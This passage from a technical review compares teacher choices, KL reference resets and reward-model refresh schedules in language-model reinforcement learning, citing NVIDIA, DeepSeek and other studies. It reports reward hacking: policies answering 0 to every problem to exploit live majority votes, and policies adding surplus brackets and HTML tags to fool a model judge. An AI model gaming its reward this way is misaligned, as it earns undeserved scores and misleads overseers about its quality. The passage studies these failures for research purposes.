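With the EMA teacher, the model ended up repeating the command that puts a box around a final answer, which the first two tasks required but tool use did not. The divergence between teacher and student fell sharply during this collapse, so the teacher had developed the same fault and was rewarding it. When Wang and colleagues excluded a random 75% of tokens from the training loss, the average after the third stage was 23.5%. This supports their view that repeated reinforcement of common tokens contributed to the collapse, although most of the drop in performance remained.

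The frozen teacher prevented the total collapse but not forgetting, and accuracy on AIME fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% after the last. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in a row with an EMA teacher and found no such loss. Their demonstrations came from outside the model, whereas SDPO puts the student's own earlier solutions in the teacher's prompt. Outside demonstrations may keep a moving teacher from drifting, but neither study tested this, and they also used different models and tasks.

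### A teacher from later in training

If a frozen teacher's weakness is that it lacks what the student has learned, a better frozen teacher should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B for 50 updates, freezing the result, and resetting the student to its starting parameters. For the first 25 updates of the new run, they used this "future" model as the teacher on problems it could solve, with its own solution in the prompt. The student averaged 41.3% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 27.5% when the starting model was the teacher.

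Much of the gain came from the teacher's parameters. When the teacher's prompt contained a solution from the student, using the starting model as teacher gave 27.5% and using the future model gave 34.1%. The future model's own solutions added the rest, but putting those solutions in the starting model's prompt gave only 23.3%. A teacher apparently makes better use of solutions written in its own style, though Zhang and colleagues did not test style separately from other differences.

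Timing also mattered, since using the same future teacher between updates 25 and 50 gave 30.2%, while using it between updates 50 and 75 gave only 28.0%. By then, the student may already have learned much of what the teacher could add, or its behavior may have become harder to change. Extra training alone does not explain the result, because on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B, the restarted student overtook one that had continued normally for the same total number of updates.

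These results partly support Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, since a more skilled teacher did help. But the current student and the EMA copy also gain skill during training, and neither helped here. The difference may be that the future model is more skilled than the student from the first update and stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues got an even higher average, 52.5%, with a future model trained with an EMA teacher. They don't explain why training with an EMA teacher produced a weak student but such a good teacher for the next one.

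Freezing the teacher is easiest to justify in Li and colleagues' image task. The student only has to recover what the teacher can already do with the full image, so the teacher doesn't need to improve during training. Updating the teacher could even harm it, since its parameters would come from a student adapted to sparse images. The frozen teacher's one-point lead fits this explanation but is too small to confirm it.

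### Limiting what the teacher decides

Developers can also reduce the damage a poor teacher can do by letting another reward decide whether an answer was good. Lin, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *VISD*, do this for questions about videos. An outside reward gives the answer an advantage A, and the teacher only changes how strongly each token shares in it. If Δ is the log of the teacher's probability over the student's, the token's weight is

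exp(sign(A) × Δ), limited to a range around 1.

In the earlier example, a correct answer would give "Therefore" a weight of 3 and "Wait" a weight of 0.2. If we limit the weights to an invented range of 0.8 to 1.2, they become 1.2 and 0.8. Both words still become more likely because the answer was correct, whereas plain self-distillation would have discouraged "Wait". Lin and colleagues use an EMA teacher to smooth out rapid fluctuations, and gradually reduce its influence during training. Because the outside reward sets the direction of each update, the choice of which copy to use as the teacher should matter less.

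### Fixed and live majority votes

Developers face a similar choice when they have no correct answers and train a model on its own majority vote. The model answers each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Developers can generate these labels once with a fixed model, or keep regenerating them with the current policy throughout training.

Live votes can improve as the policy does, while fixed votes keep their original mistakes. But a policy can exploit live votes by answering 0 to every problem, since it then always agrees with itself and earns the full reward. With fixed votes, it would earn a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 0.

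Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this exploit in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. With live votes, accuracy on mathematics at first rose about as much as it did with known answers, but it collapsed with longer training as the policy learned to give the same answer to every problem. Labels from a fixed earlier checkpoint kept training stable. These labels were less accurate than live votes might have become, but the policy couldn't change them.

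Zhang and colleagues' later experiments show that live votes need not cause a collapse in a short run. They used the student's current majority answer to choose which of its solutions went into the frozen teacher's prompt. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.8%, compared with 27.5% when the answers were known, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7%, compared with 48.8%. The frozen teacher may have helped by keeping the student near the starting model, as the KL identity suggests. They also had the future model vote when no answer had a majority among the student's attempts. If most of the future model's attempts agreed, their answer became the label and the future model also served as the teacher. The averages rose to 30.0% and 57.4%, but the label and the teacher changed together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better votes. They did not compare live votes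 with labels fixed at the start.

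## Refresh schedules in large training runs

Developers of large models can keep the starting model as the reference in the KL penalty or replace it with newer versions of the policy. They can also freeze the reward model or keep training it on new answers. Published reports describe what a developer chose and how the model turned out, but they seldom include a control, such as a second run that differs only in its refresh schedule. Most therefore show that a schedule can work without showing that it helped.

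### NVIDIA's reference resets

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Programs checked the answers, so there was no reward model to go stale. The team kept a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, because without one the policy soon settled on a narrow range of answers. But as training went on, the penalty could dominate the loss, and the policy's updates shrank.

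It seems odd that so small a coefficient could matter. Their formula for the penalty may be part of the reason. For each sample it estimates the KL divergence as

ρ − ln ρ − 1,

where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. If the reference gives a sampled text e^10 times the policy's probability, the estimate is about 22,000, and multiplying by 0.0001 still leaves 2.2. A few such samples can outweigh the rewards in a batch.

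The remedy was to reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and clear the optimiser's record of past gradients. Resets happened when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule.

The first reset comes closest to a controlled test. When the first run was extended without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept rising. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, so either could have made the difference. The rest of the eight runs also added instruction-following data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of rollouts per prompt for a time and lengthened the context.

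The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the starting model put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. These gains come from the whole training recipe, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours, and how much the resets contributed is unknown.

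NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a more regular schedule. The current policy replaces the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL divergence jumps or validation stalls, and the optimiser keeps its state. The penalty uses ½(ln ρ)² with ln ρ limited to between −10 and 10, so no sample can contribute more than 50 before the coefficient applies. After 3,000 steps with half the training context length, the model did better overall than the earlier version had after 2,000. Improvement can therefore continue without clearing the optimiser, though NVIDIA also changed several other parts of the method.

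### DeepSeek's 400-step interval

DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and rewards from programs that checked correctness and format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

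*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in the version with its supplement, explains that the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stability. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 and the training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also used the same interval, though the Qwen run had a lower learning rate.

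Guo and colleagues don't compare refreshing the reference every 400 steps with another interval or with a fixed reference, perhaps because of the expense. The R1-Zero run took 101,000 GPU-hours, about $202,000 at the rental price the supplement assumes, and a proper control would have cost the same amount again.

Other developers can't assume that a 400-step interval will suit their runs. How far a policy drifts in that many steps depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the task, so an interval that is short enough for one run could be too long for another.

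### What repeated resets add up to

A reset loosens the restraint on the policy more than it may appear to. As in the formula behind A*-PO, training to convergence under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by exp(r(y)/β), before rescaling. If that policy becomes the new reference and the reward stays the same, the next round applies the factor again. After K rounds,

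π_K(y) ∝ π0(y) × exp(K × r(y)/β).

If a run trains to the optimum on the same reward K times, each time with KL penalty β, and resets the reference to the current policy between rounds, it ends at the same policy as a single run with the original reference and a weaker penalty, β/K. A self-distillation teacher that keeps copying its student weakens the penalty in the same way.

If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.1 more than another, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by e, or about 2.7, and five rounds multiply them by 148. The resets amplify the difference equally whether it reflects real quality or an error in a frozen reward model. For example, if π0 gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 0.1 relative to equally good alternatives, it would make up 13% of answers after five rounds and 96% after ten.

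NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's long reasoning runs avoided much of this danger because programs checked the answers. Their penalties were also weighted so lightly that the formula does little to explain why they needed resets. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β at 0.001, one converged round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. The ideal end point was therefore almost perfect accuracy on any problem the starting model could ever solve, with or without resets. If the resets helped, they must have changed how training got there, perhaps by removing a pull towards old behaviour that had grown large compared with the rewards.

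### Resets against a weaker penalty

If resets work by weakening the penalty, developers could instead keep the reference fixed and lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using small language models and a frozen reward model. It tunes the penalty separately for training with and without resets. A gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results for summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4.1 nano did both for general instructions.

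| Task and policy | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

For three of the four summarisers, the gains are too large to put down to chance, given that similar runs in the study of reweighted labels varied by two or three points between seeds. That study also found that moving the reference accounted for most of its method's gain. On general instructions, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and did worse with the largest. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did worse in one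 repeat (22.3% against 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% against 38.5%). The better result came with the most accurate of the three reward models. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and often stopped early, so few resets can have taken place.

When Pythia 1B was trained to write summaries, weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain from resetting the reference. No constant penalty weight β matched it. The researchers then kept the original reference and lowered the weight to β/i in the i-th interval, which has the same ideal policy as resetting at each stage. This schedule clearly beat a constant penalty but still fell short of resets.

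Another comparison set a constant β of 0.06 against a β of 0.3 with resets every 200 steps. The two should match after five resets, and by step 1,200 their scores from the frozen reward model were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Identical policies would have had the same gold score, so the two runs must have reached different ones. The formula describes the policy training would reach if it always converged, but the outcome of a real run evidently depends on the path training takes.

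### Flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues think the route to a high score matters because some high-scoring policies are more fragile than others. When a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model, a small change in its answer often makes the score fall sharply. Real quality should usually change more gradually, so if two nearly identical answers get very different scores, one of the scores is probably wrong.

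They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose a share P of the policy's answer pairs are close together, with true rewards that differ by at most d and scores that differ by more than D, where D is larger than d. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 × (σ(D) − σ(d))² × P.

When d is 0.5, D is 2 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing, but it comes from the sharp pairs alone.

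Gradients are small where the reward is flat, which links them to resets. During training with resets, the gradient grew sharply at the start of each interval while the measured reward rose. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, random changes to the policy's parameters reduced the reward less, and the frozen reward model's loss on the policy's latest answers fell. The policy had therefore moved to a region where the frozen model judged its answers more accurately, although the loss also depends on how different the paired answers are, so easier comparisons may account for some of the improvement. The next reset then holds the policy near that region, which a weaker penalty towards the starting model does not do.

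On this account, developers should wait before resetting. Longer intervals generally gave a better gold score for the same drift, and the researchers chose 200 steps because 400 required too much compute. NVIDIA treats a stall in validation scores as a signal to reset, but in these experiments the useful part of an interval began after the measured reward had stalled. The two rules may be compatible, since NVIDIA's model had no learned reward whose accuracy could improve, but neither is safe to use in the other setting without testing.

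The mathematical argument assumes that actions vary continuously, like the position of a robot arm, and that the true reward changes smoothly. Text doesn't meet either assumption in any simple sense, and one wrong digit can ruin a solution. A reward model could also have a broad, flat region of overrated answers, where gradients would be small even though the scores are wrong.

### Training without a reference

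If flat regions matter most, an algorithm can seek them directly without a reference. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm takes a small trial step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

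On general instructions, this gradient regularisation won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons for the three model sizes, more than either a fixed or a reset reference. Another test used GSM8K school maths problems, where the reward for correctness came from either a program or a small language model acting as judge. The table shows true accuracy.

| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
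|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program did the checking, the fixed reference lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points and did not help the larger one. When a judge did the checking, the larger policy collapsed without a KL penalty, and a fixed reference prevented the collapse. The policies had learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and new HTML tags. The researchers did not tune the KL penalty, and its coefficient of 0.05 was 50 times DeepSeek's, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm in the runs checked by a program.

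Developers roughly follow this division. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 reports describe training without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a documentation page on reinforcement learning for a Nemotron model, also sets the penalty to zero. A developer who drops the penalty has no reference to refresh, but loses a safeguard that matters when the reward comes from a model.

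### A fixed anchor beside the moving one

Training can also use both a moving and a fixed reference, as *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for image generators. A fixed reference becomes a poor approximation of the current model as training proceeds, so earlier methods let the reference follow the model. When it follows too closely, the model can drift step by step into exploiting the reward. The paper's method keeps a moving reference for the main training signal and adds a KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model. The penalty's strength adapts to the reward, with the aim of allowing fast early learning and limiting exploitation later.

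In an idealised version, the fixed anchor puts a limit on what repeated resets can do. Let β₁ be the strength of the penalty towards the moving reference and β₂ the strength towards π0. If each round converges, the policy approaches

π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β₂),

up to normalisation, however many resets follow. With β₁ at 0.1, β₂ at 0.02 and a reward gap of 0.1, five rounds multiply the odds by 20, compared with 148 without the anchor. They approach 148 after many more rounds and never pass it. The moving reference then affects how quickly the policy travels, and the fixed one decides how far it can go.

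Such an anchor seems most useful with a learned reward, where the policy's total drift has to stay within the range where the labeled data makes the reward reliable. It would add little to a run like R1-Zero's, where a program computed the reward and there was good reason to let the policy move far from its starting point.

### Refreshing reward models

Refreshing a reward model requires new judgements as well as a new copy, and developers have done it for years. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported updating their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 described training a succession of reward models as new batches of comparisons arrived, with annotators comparing answers from recent versions of the chatbot. Both schedules followed the delivery of human labels. A weekly schedule is convenient for organising annotators,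 but a reward model may start to fail sooner or later than that.

In Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model judges its own answers on open-ended tasks, and training continuously updates that judge with results from tasks that programs can check. This gives the judge outside evidence, which the self-refreshed image judge lacked, but results from checkable tasks may not make it much better at judging prose.

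DeepSeek instead limited its use of reward models. Guo and colleagues avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs, and because retraining the reward models would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the work. They needed a reward model for helpfulness, which they trained on 66,000 pairs compared by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. For safety, they trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

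The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps and used these learned rewards only in the final 400. Over the whole stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and on Arena-Hard from 75.6% to 92.3%, while scores in mathematics and programming rose a little. Using frozen reward models for a few hundred steps therefore did not prevent large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. However, both tests use a language model as judge, and its preferences may overlap with those of a reward model trained on another language model's comparisons.

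The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows why the developers stopped there. In a run with the helpfulness reward, the measured reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to systematic errors in the reward model. There is no matching run with a refreshed reward model, so the evidence supports stopping in time but does not show whether new labels would have allowed useful training to continue.

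These reports show that refreshing can work at scale, but they don't establish how often to do it, because developers chose their intervals by experience, by the supply of labels or by watching for problems. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps suited one policy and one pair of reward models. Another developer would have to find their own limit by tracking performance on something the reward model does not score, as DeepSeek did with Codeforces.
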